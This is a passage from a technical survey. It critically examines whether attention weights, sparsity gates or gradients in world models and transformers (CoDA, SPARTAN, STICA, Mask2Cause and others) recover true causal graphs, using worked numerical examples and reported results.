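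Causal-JEPA describes the attention maps as a qualitative proxy and warns against treating them as recovered causal graphs. This caution is justified because a few well-chosen examples can't show how often the most attended object is the right one. Concentrated attention may also look convincing even when it is wrong.

Nam and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not test Causal-JEPA against known temporal causal graphs. They explain that PHYRE provides no such graphs but indicate that CLEVRER does. A researcher could therefore score every attention weight between two objects in a trained Causal-JEPA model against the true local graph for the CLEVRER videos, then do the same for the change in the prediction when another object's slot replaces the original.

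## World models that read attention as a causal graph

Nam and colleagues warn against treating Causal-JEPA's attention maps as recovered causal graphs. Several other world models use attention this way, usually because a later step of the method needs a definite list of edges.

### How CoDA gets a graph from attention

Pitis and colleagues developed counterfactual data augmentation (CoDA), which makes new training data by swapping objects between recordings. The method needs a local causal graph showing which objects influence which others at a given moment. To get this graph, they trained a transformer with one attention head per layer to predict every object's next state from the present states and the action, with the sole objective of reducing prediction error. They then multiplied the attention matrices of all the layers and kept the entries above a threshold.

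For example, suppose the network has two layers and there are three balls. In layer 2, A gives a weight of 0.90 to itself, 0.08 to B and 0.02 to C. The weights in layer 1 are:

| Ball being updated | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

A's combined weight on B is 0.90 × 0.03 + 0.08 × 0.85 + 0.02 × 0.01, or about 0.095. By the same calculation, its combined weight on C is about 0.041. Pitis and colleagues used a threshold of 0.05 in one environment and 0.02 in another. With 0.05, only B would have an edge to A, but with 0.02, C would have one too.

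They chose 0.05 by comparing the predicted edges with the true ones from the simulator. The other environment had no true graph, so they chose 0.02 by looking at the results. Anyone working with real recordings would have to do the same.

Attention rollout also multiplies attention matrices, but it first adds the identity matrix to account for the residual connection. The CoDA paper describes layers with no residual connection, so even information about a ball's own past has to pass through the ball's attention to itself.

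The justification for multiplying comes from ordinary feed-forward networks. If the slope of the activation function never exceeds 1, an output's sensitivity to an input is at most the corresponding entry in the product of the absolute weight matrices, so a small entry guarantees a small sensitivity. This guarantee no longer holds when CoDA replaces the weight matrices with attention matrices. The network also passes each token through a learned value function, which can be steep. If that function is three times as sensitive to a change in C as to a change in B, the prediction for A could depend more on C, despite C's smaller combined weight. Changing a token also changes the attention weights, which the product leaves out.

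### What CoDA uses the graph for

If two balls are far apart, a recording of one tells us what it would have done wherever the other had been. CoDA uses this to combine pieces of different recordings:

1. It computes the local graphs of two recorded transitions, each of which gives the state before and after one time step.
2. It looks for a group of objects that has no edges to or from the rest in either graph.
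3. It copies that group's states, before and after, from one transition into the other.
4. It computes the graph of the result and discards it if the group is no longer separate, for example because the copied ball has landed right next to another one.

This can produce an enormous amount of data. In an example from Pitis and colleagues, 80 per cent of 2,000 transitions with four objects contain no collision. Each object's motion can then come from any of those 1,600 transitions, which gives 1,600⁴, or about 6.5 trillion, combinations.

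A missing edge in the graph does more harm than an extra one. It can create a recording in which two balls pass through each other, whereas an extra edge only prevents a swap that would have been fine. CoDA can therefore work with a graph that has too many edges, even though such a graph would describe poorly what causes what.

### How well CoDA's graph worked

Pitis and colleagues tested this directly in a simulation of four shapes that bounce around a square and sometimes collide. They compared the combined attention weights with the true local graphs on held-out data, at every possible threshold, and report that the transformer nearly solved the task. But when Seitzer and colleagues later tried the same method in their own environments, it did no better than chance.

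Part of the difference may come from which edges each paper scored. The true graphs in CoDA's test include each shape's dependence on its own past, which is always present and easy to find. Since collisions are uncommon, a network could score well mainly by identifying these self-edges. Seitzer and colleagues scored only the edge from the action to the object, which is present only some of the time.

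CoDA's indirect test was whether the extra data helped an agent learn a version of the game Pong from a fixed set of recordings. The table gives the agent's mean success with the recordings alone, with an equal amount of CoDA data added, and with an equal amount of data that the same transformer generated by predicting next states.

| Recorded transitions | Recordings only | With CoDA data | With the transformer's predictions |
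|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 13.2 | 43.8 | 12.2 |
| 50,000 | 22.8 | 66.6 | 17.4 |
| 100,000 | 63.0 | 77.8 | 25.9 |
| 250,000 | 78.2 | 85.0 | 44.2 |

CoDA helped most when recordings were scarce. The last column is more surprising, because the network's attention was useful even though its predictions made the agent worse. Pitis and colleagues argue that identifying which objects are independent is generally easier than predicting exactly what they will do. This is plausible for Pong, where the ball spends most of its time away from the paddles.

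However, the success rates don't show that the individual edges were right. A useful control would have swapped objects as if they never interacted. The researchers tried this in a different experiment, where they fitted a forecasting model to only 2,000 transitions, and even these swaps reduced overfitting a little. Some of the benefit in Pong could come from the same effect. In the simulation with bouncing shapes, agents learned faster with the learned graph than without CoDA, but they did better still with the true graph, and the paper calls the gap sizable.

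CoDA also sped up learning in two tasks with a simulated robot arm, but there it used a hand-written rule instead of attention. The rule treated objects as independent if they were more than 10 centimetres apart.

Their next method, *MoCoDA* (Pitis, Creager and colleagues, 2022), assumed that the local graph was already available and treated learning it as a separate, open problem. Having a correct graph helped in a task where a robot had to sweep two boxes to the same side of a table, having only seen recordings of one box being moved. The best agent succeeded 84.0 per cent of the time with data from a model that used the graph. The success rate was 26.0 per cent with data from a model that ignored it.

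### Causality scores in STICA

*Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) describes STICA, a system whose world model is a transformer with ordinary attention. STICA instead puts the causal graph in its policy network, which chooses the agent's actions, and its value network, which estimates future reward.

In STICA, a small network gives each object a causality score between 0 and 1. The policy network has an extra token that gathers information from the objects and determines the action. STICA multiplies this token's attention weight on each object by the object's score, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose the token gives 0.4 to a button the agent should press, 0.4 to a vase and 0.2 to itself. If the button has a score of 0.9 and the vase 0.1, the weights become 0.36, 0.04 and 0.20, which rescale to 0.60, 0.07 and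 0.33.

Attention between two objects with scores p and q changes too. STICA multiplies it by

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

which is close to 1 if both scores are high or both are low, and close to 0 if one is high and the other low. This stops the vase from reaching the action indirectly, through the button's token.

The designers wrote the graph by hand. In it, relevant objects affect the action and irrelevant ones don't, and the system learns only which objects are relevant. An arrow from the button to the action also means something different from an arrow between two balls. The policy network computes the action from its tokens, so the scores help create the dependence they describe, and no experiment on the button could show that the scores were wrong about the environment.

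STICA's average return over eight navigation tasks was 12.38, compared with 10.20 for DreamerV3, the best of the other agents. Removing the causality scores lowered STICA's performance substantially in the two tasks where Nishimoto and Matsubara tried it. The value network attended almost only to the target with the scores, but to many other objects without them. This is good evidence that agents benefit from ignoring irrelevant objects, but the experiments don't compare the scores with a causal graph.

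Nishimoto and Matsubara say they use "causality" to mean dependency between tokens, "not in the context of causal inference". The planner in *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* reuses these scores, which that paper calls learned relevance weights. This is a better name, because readers who see "causality" in a title would expect a claim about interventions.

### SPARTAN's random gates

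SPARTAN makes a much stronger claim, that its attention pattern is the local causal graph. Lei and colleagues start from a weakness in CoDA's approach. Ordinary training doesn't discourage a network from spreading its attention over irrelevant objects, so a threshold on attention weights may include some of those objects or leave out the relevant one.

Their solution is to make connections cost something. In each layer, SPARTAN places a gate between every pair of tokens. The gate Aᵢⱼ is 1 if token i can receive information from token j and 0 if it can't, and the network draws it at random with

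P(Aᵢⱼ = 1) = σ(qᵢ · kⱼ)

where q and k are the query and key, and σ is the function 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any score into a probability. The layer then computes

outputᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

with the usual attention weights w and values v. (Training needs gradients, which don't exist for a random choice between 0 and 1, so the researchers use a standard approximation called the Gumbel-softmax trick.)

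With ordinary attention, a weight of 0.01 can transmit as much as a weight of 1 if the value vector is 100 times as long. If a gate instead opens at random, once in 100 attempts, a longer vector can't make up for it, because the information is missing the other 99 times. So if the network needs a token to predict accurately, it has to keep that token's gate open nearly all the time.

In the paper's equation, a token can still slightly affect the output when its gate is closed, because the gate removes the token's value from the sum but the softmax still counts the token when it divides up the weights. Suppose a ball's score for itself is 5, its score for C is −5, and the key vectors have 64 dimensions. C's gate then opens less than 1 per cent of the time, but the softmax still assigns C a weight of 0.22, leaving 0.78 for the ball itself. If C moves and its score falls to −10, the ball's weight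 on itself rises to 0.87, so C has affected the output even though its gate is closed. A missing edge in SPARTAN's graph therefore doesn't strictly guarantee that the prediction ignores the object. Leaving closed tokens out of the softmax would fix this.

### Counting paths

If B receives information from C in layer 1 and A receives it from B in layer 2, C can affect A without an open gate between them. SPARTAN keeps track of such detours with a path matrix:

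Ā = (A⁽ᴸ⁾ + I) … (A⁽²⁾ + I)(A⁽¹⁾ + I)

Here A⁽¹⁾ contains the gates in layer 1, L is the number of layers, and I is the identity matrix, which represents the residual connection. The entry in row i and column j is the number of routes information can take from token j to token i. SPARTAN draws an edge if there is at least one route.

In the example, the entry for A and C is 1. If A could also receive information from B in both layers, the entry for A and B would be 2, because the information could move from B to A in either layer and stay in place in the other. The calculation resembles CoDA's, but it multiplies gates instead of weights, so it doesn't require choosing a threshold.

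Training then looks for the network with the fewest paths that still predicts well. A simple way to do this would be to add a fixed penalty for each path to the prediction error, but Lei and colleagues found the result too sensitive to the size of the penalty. If it was too large, the network closed every gate. They therefore set a target for the error, equal to the error of a fully connected model, and minimised

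(error − target) + paths / λ

where λ changes during training. It starts high, so paths cost almost nothing and the network can concentrate on its predictions. While the error is above the target, λ grows. Once the error falls below it, λ shrinks, paths become more expensive, and the network starts closing gates that it can do without. In the training curves, the number of paths first rises and then gradually falls, while the error stays low.

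The target applies to the average error, so training may still remove an edge that improves the predictions only slightly. The remaining edges are there because the network needed them for prediction.

### Comparisons with true graphs

Lei and colleagues tested SPARTAN in two simulated environments, Pong and CREATE, and on recordings of real traffic. Their version of Pong has a ball, two paddles that follow it and a score. CREATE is a physics simulation with balls, walls, ladders and cannons. The traffic task is to predict where one vehicle will go, given about 50 other vehicles and 800 lines on a map. They compared SPARTAN with a standard transformer, whose attention they thresholded as in CoDA, and with a model that learns one fixed graph for all situations.

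The table gives the SHD, the average number of edges by which each graph differs from the reference graph. The units of prediction error differ between environments.

| Measure | SPARTAN | Transformer | Fixed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHD in Pong | 1.51 | 6.37 | 5.42 |
| SHD in CREATE | 1.17 | 6.29 | 8.77 |
| SHD in traffic | 6.84 | 10.6 | – |
| Prediction error in Pong | 8.60 | 8.83 | 11.36 |
| Prediction error in CREATE | 246.6 | 265.5 | 277.4 |
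| Prediction error in traffic | 0.52 | 0.51 | – |

In both simulations, SPARTAN's graphs had less than a quarter as many wrong edges as the graphs made by thresholding the transformer's attention, and its predictions were slightly better. In Pong, the transformer's graph wrongly included an edge from the score to the ball. So two models can predict about equally well yet produce very different graphs, and prediction error doesn't show which graph to trust.

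The comparison with thresholded attention gave the transformer an advantage, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave it the lowest SHD. They point out that this requires the true graph, which nobody has in practice. The transformer would presumably have done worse with a threshold chosen by inspection.

The size of the scores is harder to interpret. In Pong, the only permanent edges between objects run from the ball to the two paddles. A very high threshold would remove all edges between objects, and the resulting graph would usually miss just those two. The transformer's best score of 6.37 therefore suggests that the SHD also counts other edges, such as self-edges or the edges from altered rules described below. It's safer to compare the scores with each other than to read 1.51 as a small number of mistakes about which objects interact.

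SPARTAN also used information that an archive of videos wouldn't provide. The simulators supplied the outline of every object, so each token represented one object. The training data included interventions. The researchers used seven versions of Pong and five of CREATE, with changes such as added gravity, a cannon that doesn't fire, or a paddle that moves away from the ball. The model received a learned token identifying the version, but no labels showing which objects the change affected. An edge from this token to an object marked the object as affected.

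These tokens helped SPARTAN adapt to new rules. Given five recordings from an altered environment, it could adapt by adjusting only one token, and it consistently reached lower errors than the other models. But the training data included interventions, so we can't tell from the SHD results how much sparsity would achieve without them.

Even on the traffic recordings, which contain no interventions, SPARTAN came closer to the reference graph than the transformer did. That graph consists of people's judgements about which vehicles matter to the driver. Lei and colleagues describe these labels as subjective and use them only as a qualitative guide. SPARTAN's lower SHD on traffic therefore shows that its edges match human judgement more closely, which makes them plausible but not necessarily correct.

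### The same penalty in another architecture

Petri, Asprino and Gangemi (2025), in *Learning Local Causal World Models with State Space Models and Attention*, applied SPARTAN's penalty to a different kind of world model. A state-space layer first predicts how each object would develop by itself, and an attention layer then adds the interactions. (A state-space layer carries a running summary of the past from one time step to the next.)

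The paper treats attention weights as a measure of correlation between variables, and therefore as an indication of how likely a causal relationship is. It cites CoDA, SPARTAN and *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) as precedents. A hidden common cause can invalidate the step from correlation to likely causation, and the paper offers no argument for that step. Its experiments, which again use Pong, are more informative. The "sparse transformer" in them is the researchers' own reconstruction of SPARTAN.

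| Model | Prediction error (× 10⁻⁴) | SHD |
|---|---|---|
| State-space model with the penalty | 2.90 | 1.41 |
| Sparse transformer | 5.27 | 11.15 |
| State-space model without the penalty | 3.46 | 16.40 |
| Transformer without the penalty | 5.34 | 16.81 |

Without the penalty, both models drew edges between all pairs of objects. This supports the claim that sparsity is necessary, at least for this way of reading a graph from the network. But sparsity doesn't seem to be sufficient, because the sparse transformer's SHD was 11.15, while Lei and colleagues report 1.51 for SPARTAN.

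Petri and colleagues attribute the difference to implementation details, but they couldn't check this directly because the code for SPARTAN's experiments had not been released. One such detail may be the gates. In their equations, the gate is the probability σ(q · k) instead of a random draw, so the network could again make up for a nearly closed gate with a longer value vector. However, the state-space model did well with the same soft gates, so this can't be the whole explanation. Their graphs also include the border of the playing field as an object, which changes the number of possible mistakes. The figure of 1.51 is probably best treated as promising but unconfirmed until someone repeats the original experiment.

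### Removing irrelevant objects

An SHD compares two graphs but doesn't show what a model's predictions depend on. Lei and colleagues tested this separately by deleting objects from the scene. For each object, they removed everything that was not among its true causes at that moment and measured how much the prediction error changed, in either direction. If a model relies only on true causes, its error should not change.

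The transformer's error changed by 1,140 per cent in Pong, 138 per cent in CREATE and 33 per cent in traffic. SPARTAN's error changed much less. In CREATE, it had the smallest change of any model, while the fixed graph's error changed by 74 per cent. In traffic, SPARTAN's change was below the 22 per cent that an earlier study achieved by training on modified scenes.

The fixed graph did well in Pong, with a change of only 22 per cent, even though its SHD was almost as bad as the transformer's (5.42 against 6.37). A count of wrong edges can therefore be a poor predictor of how a model behaves when objects disappear. One reason is that SHD counts missing edges as well as extra ones, and removing an object can't affect a model that already didn't use it.

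Lei and colleagues take the transformer's large errors as a sign that it had learned spurious correlations. That may be right, but scenes with missing objects are also unlike any in the transformer's training data, and removing a token makes softmax redistribute its weight to the others. SPARTAN's random gates, by contrast, cut off tokens throughout training, so the model regularly had to predict without them. Training an ordinary transformer with randomly hidden objects and repeating the test could separate the two explanations.

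### What sparsity can't remove

The argument for SPARTAN is that a false edge adds a penalty and a missing true edge makes predictions worse, so the best model has exactly the true edges. This works if every false edge is useless for prediction. In the earlier sailing example, an unrecorded wind tilts one boat, X, and then another, Y, so the false edge from X to Y is very useful for predicting Y.

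Without X, the best possible error variance for Y is 1.25, and with X it is 0.45. A fully connected model would reach 0.45, so that becomes SPARTAN's target. If the gate from X to Y is open with probability p, the lowest achievable error is

1.25 − 0.80p

which meets the target only if p is 1. The sparsest accurate model therefore keeps the gate permanently open, and its graph has exactly one edge between the boats, which is false. The random gates make this result more certain, since they prevent the network from using X while appearing to ignore it. This model would also fail the object-removal test. X is not a cause of Y, but deleting it would raise the error by 178 per cent.

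This problem couldn't appear in the simulated environments, because every object that mattered had a token. If we also give the wind a token with an accurate value, sparsity works as intended. The error is 0.25 with or without X, so training can close the gate from X and keep the one from the wind. Nothing in an ordinary transformer's training would push it to stop attending to X.

With the noisy wind gauge from the same example, the best error is 0.36 using both the gauge and X, and 0.45 using either one alone. If the target is 0.36, both edges stay. If the target is relaxed to 0.45, one edge can be removed, but the penalty is the same whichever one is removed, because a graph with an edge from the boat is just as sparse and accurate as one with an edge from the gauge.

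A sparsity penalty can even replace true edges with a false one. Suppose a lift sounds an alarm if its three passengers together weigh too much, and a display shows their exact total weight a moment earlier. The alarm doesn't use the display. The true graph has three edges to the alarm, one from each passenger, but a model can predict the alarm perfectly with a single edge from the display. The penalty is smaller for one edge than for three, so it favours the wrong graph, which falsely implies that unplugging the display could silence the alarm.

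True edges can also disappear without another edge replacing them. In the earlier example of one gear turning another at a constant speed, SPARTAN's residual connection carries the second gear's own motion without adding to the penalty, so closing the gate from the first gear removes a path and leaves the error unchanged.

Lei and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out such cases. They build on causal-discovery methods with theoretical guarantees, but they prove nothing about scenes whose objects change between samples. They also leave open what conditions allow a local causal graph to be identified from data.

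## When a trained forecaster recovers causal structure

Lei and colleagues do not establish when data on moving objects identify the causal graph, but other researchers have answers for simpler data. Under certain conditions, a network trained only to predict learns the causal graph, and in the clearest case its attention weights show the graph directly.

### A fixed graph in the first layer

*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) studies sequences of symbols with a hidden causal graph. Each position has at most one parent, which is an earlier position. The graph is the same for every sequence, but each sequence has its own transition probabilities, which specify how a symbol depends on the one at its parent position. For example, the child of an A might usually be a B in one sequence and a C in another. The last symbol is random, and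 the network has to predict what its child would be.

A transformer with two attention layers can solve this task as follows:

1. In the first layer, each position attends to its parent and copies the parent's symbol.
2. In the second layer, the last position attends to every position whose parent has the same symbol as the last position.
3. The network averages the symbols at those positions.

For example, if the last symbol is A and the earlier As had the children B, B and C, the network predicts B with probability two thirds.

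Nichani and colleagues prove that training finds this solution. At the start, each position divides its attention equally among itself and all earlier positions. Training then shifts its attention towards the positions that share the most information with it. Suppose the symbols are coins, and coins 2 and 3 each match their parent, coin 1, 80 per cent of the time. Coin 3 then matches coin 2 only 68 per cent of the time. The proof measures shared information using χ²-mutual information, which is 0.36 for coins 1 and 3 and 0.13 for coins 2 and 3. For coin 3, the push towards coin 1 is proportional to 0.36, and the push towards coin 2 is proportional to at most 0.24, the average of the two figures.

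In graphs of this kind, a symbol's parent is always the most informative earlier position, because anything another earlier position reveals about the symbol has to pass through the parent. By the end of training, the parent receives nearly all the attention, and the remainder is at most a constant divided by the sequence length.

So a large weight can mark a true edge for a provable reason, but a reader still has to know which weights to look at. The second layer connects the last position to positions with a matching parent, and these connections aren't causal edges. A position without a parent also keeps dividing its attention equally. If position 2 has no parent, it still gives half its attention to position 1, so a threshold of 0.4 would produce a false edge.

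The proof covers a simplified network without feed-forward layers. Nichani and colleagues fixed most of its parameters at zero, after seeing which ones trained networks used, and trained the two layers one after the other. They found the same pattern in experiments that trained all the parameters together. If each position has several parents, a network with one head per parent can solve the task. Networks trained on graphs with two or three parents learned this arrangement, but there is no proof that training must find it.

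A more serious limit for world models is that every parent must appear in the sequence. Nichani and colleagues compare training to an algorithm that chooses the most informative earlier position as the parent. If coin 1 were missing from the sequence, that algorithm would choose coin 2 as the parent of coin 3, although neither coin affects the other.

### A graph that changes between contexts

Wei, Chen and colleagues reversed this arrangement in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They kept the transition probabilities the same and let the graph change. The network receives several example sequences that share one graph and must infer that graph to predict a new sequence.

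Suppose again that a coin matches its parent with probability 0.8, and that the parent of coin 3 is either coin 1 or coin 2. In ten examples, coin 3 matches coin 1 eight times and coin 2 five times. Each extra match makes a candidate four times as likely (0.8 divided by 0.2). If both were equally likely beforehand, coin 1 is now 4³, or 64, times as likely as coin 2 to be the parent, which gives it a probability of 64/65, or about 0.98.

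Wei and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can produce exactly these probabilities as its attention weights. The first layer collects the symbols that appeared at the same position in earlier examples. The second layer then gives each candidate parent a weight of

wₕⱼ = exp(Σ log π(xₕ | xⱼ)) / Σₘ exp(Σ log π(xₕ | xₘ))

where π is the transition probability, the sums inside the exponentials run over the examples, and m runs over all the candidates. This has the same form as softmax, with the log-likelihood of each candidate as its score. An attention weight of 0.98 therefore means that the edge exists with a probability of 0.98, which is a much clearer meaning than attention weights usually have.

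That proof concerns a network whose parameters the researchers chose. In their experiments, trained networks came close to the same solution. The second layer's attention matched the true parents, although a few of the first layer's ten heads did nothing useful. For continuous variables, the trained networks still predicted well, but the architecture can't do the ideal calculation exactly.

The informative weights here are in the second layer, but in the fixed-graph task they were in the first. Someone who read the wrong layer would see copying between examples instead of the causal graph. The graph also stays the same across the examples in a context, so the network can compare them. A billiards video doesn't provide such a set of examples, because the local causal graph may change between frames.

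### Independence tests on a GPT's attention

In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues extract a graph from a GPT, a transformer that generates a sequence one token at a time. Their method uses the attention weights to calculate correlations between tokens, then tests which correlations other tokens can explain, rather than treating each weight as an edge.

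The method relies on an analogy with linear causal models, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus independent noise. If G contains the direct effects and U the noise, solving the equations gives

X = (I − G)⁻¹ U

where (I − G)⁻¹ contains the total effect of each variable on each other one, along all paths. An attention layer also computes weighted sums, Z = AV. Rohekar and colleagues treat the values V as the noise and the outputs Z as the variables. They divide each row of the attention matrix A by the weight the token gives itself, and treat the result as the matrix of total effects.

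Suppose token 2 gives a weight of 0.4 to token 1 and 0.6 to itself, and token 3 gives 0.2 to token 1, 0.3 to token 2 and 0.5 to itself. After the division, the total effect of token 1 on token 2 is 0.67, that of token 2 on token 3 is 0.6, and that of token 1 on token 3 is 0.4. Since 0.67 × 0.6 is 0.4, the path through token 2 accounts for the whole effect of token 1 on token 3. The method would therefore draw no direct edge from token 1 to token 3, although the raw attention map shows a weight of 0.2.

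With real attention matrices, the method multiplies the rescaled matrix by its transpose to get the covariances, then removes the edge between any two tokens that test as independent given some of the others. It produces a separate graph for every sequence and every head in the last layer, and can allow for hidden common causes. The GPT's mask fixes the order of the tokens, so the method doesn't have to determine the direction of an effect between two tokens.

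Treating the values as independent noise is a big assumption. By the last layer, the vectors of related tokens already contain information from one another, so their values are probably correlated. The calculation also doesn't use the actual values, so an attention sink with a value close to zero could appear to cause nearly everything.

#### Othello and chess

Rohekar and colleagues applied the method to two GPTs that other researchers had trained to predict moves, one on about 132,000 real Othello games and the other on about 2.9 million chess games. The test sequences were random legal moves, so they looked quite different from games people play to win.

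For each sequence, they calculated a structural confidence score,

R = H(independent) − H(dependent)

where H is the entropy of the tests' p-values, calculated separately for the tests that found independence and the tests that found dependence. If two tokens really are independent, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, which makes the entropy high. If they clearly depend on each other, the p-values bunch up near zero and the entropy is low. A high score therefore means that the tests gave clear answers.

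In both games, the GPT was more likely to choose a legal next move when the score was high. For Othello, sequences followed by a legal move had higher average scores at every length tested, and the difference was significant for lengths from 15 to 22 moves. When the researchers tested pairs of tokens without accounting for other tokens, the difference was significant at only one length. The tests therefore seem to extract information that raw attention weights don't show. Removing high-scoring heads also hurt the model's ability to choose legal moves more than removing low-scoring heads did.

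None of these results shows that the edges are right, because the score measures how clear the test results were, and a clear result can be wrong. Rohekar and colleagues also write that the GPT fails to capture a causal structure when it makes an illegal move, but a difference in average scores doesn't support so strong a claim.

It isn't even clear what the graphs should be compared with. Each node is a token that stands for a move. In an Othello game that the researchers show, the edges match the rules. Moves 0 and 1 changed the board in ways that made move 3 possible, and the graph has an arrow from each to move 3. A simulator could check this kind of dependence by changing the earlier move. In their chess example, however, they explain an arrow from White's first move to one of Black's moves by saying that White's move led Black to play that move. This explanation is about a player's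 decision, and it would be false for a sequence of random moves.

The calculation uses only attention weights, so the graph most directly describes how the GPT combines tokens in its last layer. The Othello example suggests that the graph may sometimes match the game as well. Finding out how often would require comparing many graphs with a simulator's answers, which Rohekar and colleagues did not do.

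### Gradients instead of attention

Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, also start with an ordinary transformer trained to predict, but they decline to use its attention weights. They measure how strongly each prediction responds to small changes in each past value. According to their theorem, variable j has a direct effect on variable i after a lag of ℓ steps if and only if

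E[(∂ log p(xᵢ(t) | past) / ∂xⱼ(t − ℓ))²] > 0

The quantity being squared is how much the log probability of the observed outcome changes when the earlier value of j changes slightly. It is zero everywhere only if that value adds no information about i beyond what the rest of the past provides.

As in other lagged methods, effects must take at least one time step and the faithfulness assumption must hold. The recorded history must be long enough to include every parent. Hidden processes are allowed only if they carry no further information about the non-parent variables once the parents are known. The wind in the sailing example violates this last condition, so the method would draw a false edge between the boats.

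As Wang and colleagues say, the theorem applies to any model that fits the data well enough, not only to transformers. In many of their tests, a convolutional network did about as well as their deep transformer. The word "inherently" in the title therefore overstates the role of the architecture.

Attention revealed little about the causal graph in four-layer transformers, but in one-layer transformers it was much more accurate and agreed better with gradients. This is consistent with the findings of Nichani and colleagues, since information from different tokens hasn't yet mixed in the first layer.

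In practice, they use a modified form of gradient times input called layer-wise relevance propagation. They average the size of the relevance scores over the recordings and keep the few strongest candidates for each variable. The table gives F1 scores on simulated data. VAR-LiNGAM is a method for linear systems, and TCDF is an attention-based method described below.

| Data | Transformer gradients | PCMCI | VAR-LiNGAM | TCDF |
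|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 10 variables | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Linear, 100 variables | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Nonlinear, 25 variables | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Nonlinear, 100 variables | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

The transformer's gradients do as well as a good linear method on linear data and much better on nonlinear data. The comparison with PCMCI is less fair. On the linear data with ten variables, PCMCI found every true edge but added about 25 false ones. It keeps every link that passes a significance test, and with at least 50,000 samples even very weak associations can pass. Judging by its precision and error counts, the transformer kept exactly three parents per variable, the average number the researchers set in the simulator. Keeping only PCMCI's three strongest candidates for each variable might have removed most of its false edges too.

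The same rule spoils the test with hidden variables. The transformer's F1 score fell from 0.95 with no hidden variables to 0.60 with ten, which Wang and colleagues attribute to spurious links. But the method found every true edge in every test. Judging from the published figures, it always drew 30 edges, while the number of true edges between recorded variables fell from about 27 to 13. With ten hidden variables, even a perfect ranking would have scored about 0.60. The boat example gives a good reason to expect hidden variables to produce false edges, but this experiment doesn't measure that effect.

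Changing graphs were harder to recover. Wang and colleagues divided some linear recordings into segments, each with its own graph. With a million samples, the F1 score was 0.79 for two segments, 0.50 for five and 0.25 for ten. The local causal graph of a billiard table would change far more often than the graphs in these recordings.

On three benchmarks based on real air-quality, traffic and medical data, the transformer's AUROC was 0.87, 0.70 and 0.72. The transformers had only one layer and were trained with a penalty to keep their gradients sparse. A small feed-forward network scored 0.91, 0.63 and 0.87 when the graph was read from it in the same way.

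### Building the graph into the network

Other methods use a network designed around the graph they are meant to find. TCDF, which Meike Nauta, Doina Bucur and Christin Seifert introduced in 2019, uses convolutional networks with attention, one for each variable it predicts. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, TCDF drew few edges. On the linear data with ten variables, all the edges it drew were correct, but it found only 47 per cent of the true ones. On the nonlinear data with 25 variables, it found 4 per cent.

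Attention can also supply candidates for a separate test. *Mask2Cause* (Muhammad, Shivkant and Subramani, 2026) describes a method called CSAM that combines attention weights and then verifies them by permutation. A permutation test typically shuffles a candidate cause's values and checks whether the predictions get worse. This shows whether the model depends on the candidate, not whether the candidate has a causal influence. The false edge between the boats would easily pass, because shuffling the first boat's tilt would raise the error variance for the second from 0.45 to 2.05.

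Muhammad and colleagues' own method, Mask2Cause, makes the graph a part of the network. Each variable's recent history becomes one token, and a learned matrix A, with entries between 0 and 1, controls how much each token can receive from each other token. The attention score becomes

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + log(Aᵢⱼ + δ)

where δ is a small constant that prevents the logarithm of zero. When Aᵢⱼ is close to 1, the score hardly changes. When it is close to 0, the score falls steeply and token j is almost shut out. All layers and heads share the same matrix, and no other part of the network passes information between variables. During training, a penalty on the entries of A discourages unnecessary edges, and each variable always keeps access to its own past.

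SPARTAN also has gates and a penalty, but its gates depend on the current state and open at random. Mask2Cause learns one graph for the entire recording, and its gates can be partly open, so the network could cancel the effect of a nearly closed gate. If A is 0.01, the logarithm lowers the score by about 4.6, but the network could raise the rest of the score by the same amount. Every head that uses the token would have to do this separately, so it may not happen often. If Mask2Cause has more than one layer, information can also travel through the indirect paths that SPARTAN counts.

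Mask2Cause can find causes that affect only how variable something is. In the earlier example, a buoy's height has a variance of 1 in calm weather and 9 in a storm, and a flag showing the weather did not help a network trained on squared error. Mask2Cause can instead predict a mean and a variance, and train on the probability they give to the actual height. Without the flag, the best single variance is 5, and the part of the average loss that depends on the variance is ½ ln 5, or 0.80. With the flag, that part falls to the average of ½ ln 1 and ½ ln 9, or 0.55, so using the flag now lowers the loss.

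Muhammad and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which causes affected only the variance. The AUROC was 1.000 for the version that predicts the variance and 0.521, close to chance, for the version trained on squared error. A graph read from a forecaster can therefore miss real causes because using them does not lower the training loss. Many world models, including Causal-JEPA, train on squared error.

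They assume the earlier conditions for reading a lagged dependence as a causal edge, and also that every combination of values is possible, that the process stays the same over time, and that its memory is limited. When they added hidden common causes to linear data, the scores for edges between the affected variables rose, as the boat example would suggest, but hidden causes had little effect in a chaotic system. When the graph switched during a recording, the method returned roughly the union of the graphs. For a billiard table, that union would again have an arrow between almost every pair of balls.

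### Five controls on a weight readout

Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*, thought at first that they had found a graph inside a forecaster. They had trained Mamba, a state-space model, to predict the next step of several time series. They then read a graph from

S = |W_out W_in|

where W_in turns the variables into internal features and W_out turns features back into predictions. A large entry in row i and column j would mean that j affects i. In early experiments, these graphs were often right, and adding data from interventions seemed to improve them.

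This readout is a product of two weight matrices and doesn't use attention. It is the same for every input and ignores everything that happens in the network between the two matrices. The study therefore tests the broader idea that training on prediction leaves a causal graph in a network's parameters, but it doesn't test attention maps or gradients that follow the whole network. Lade and colleagues applied five controls to their result.

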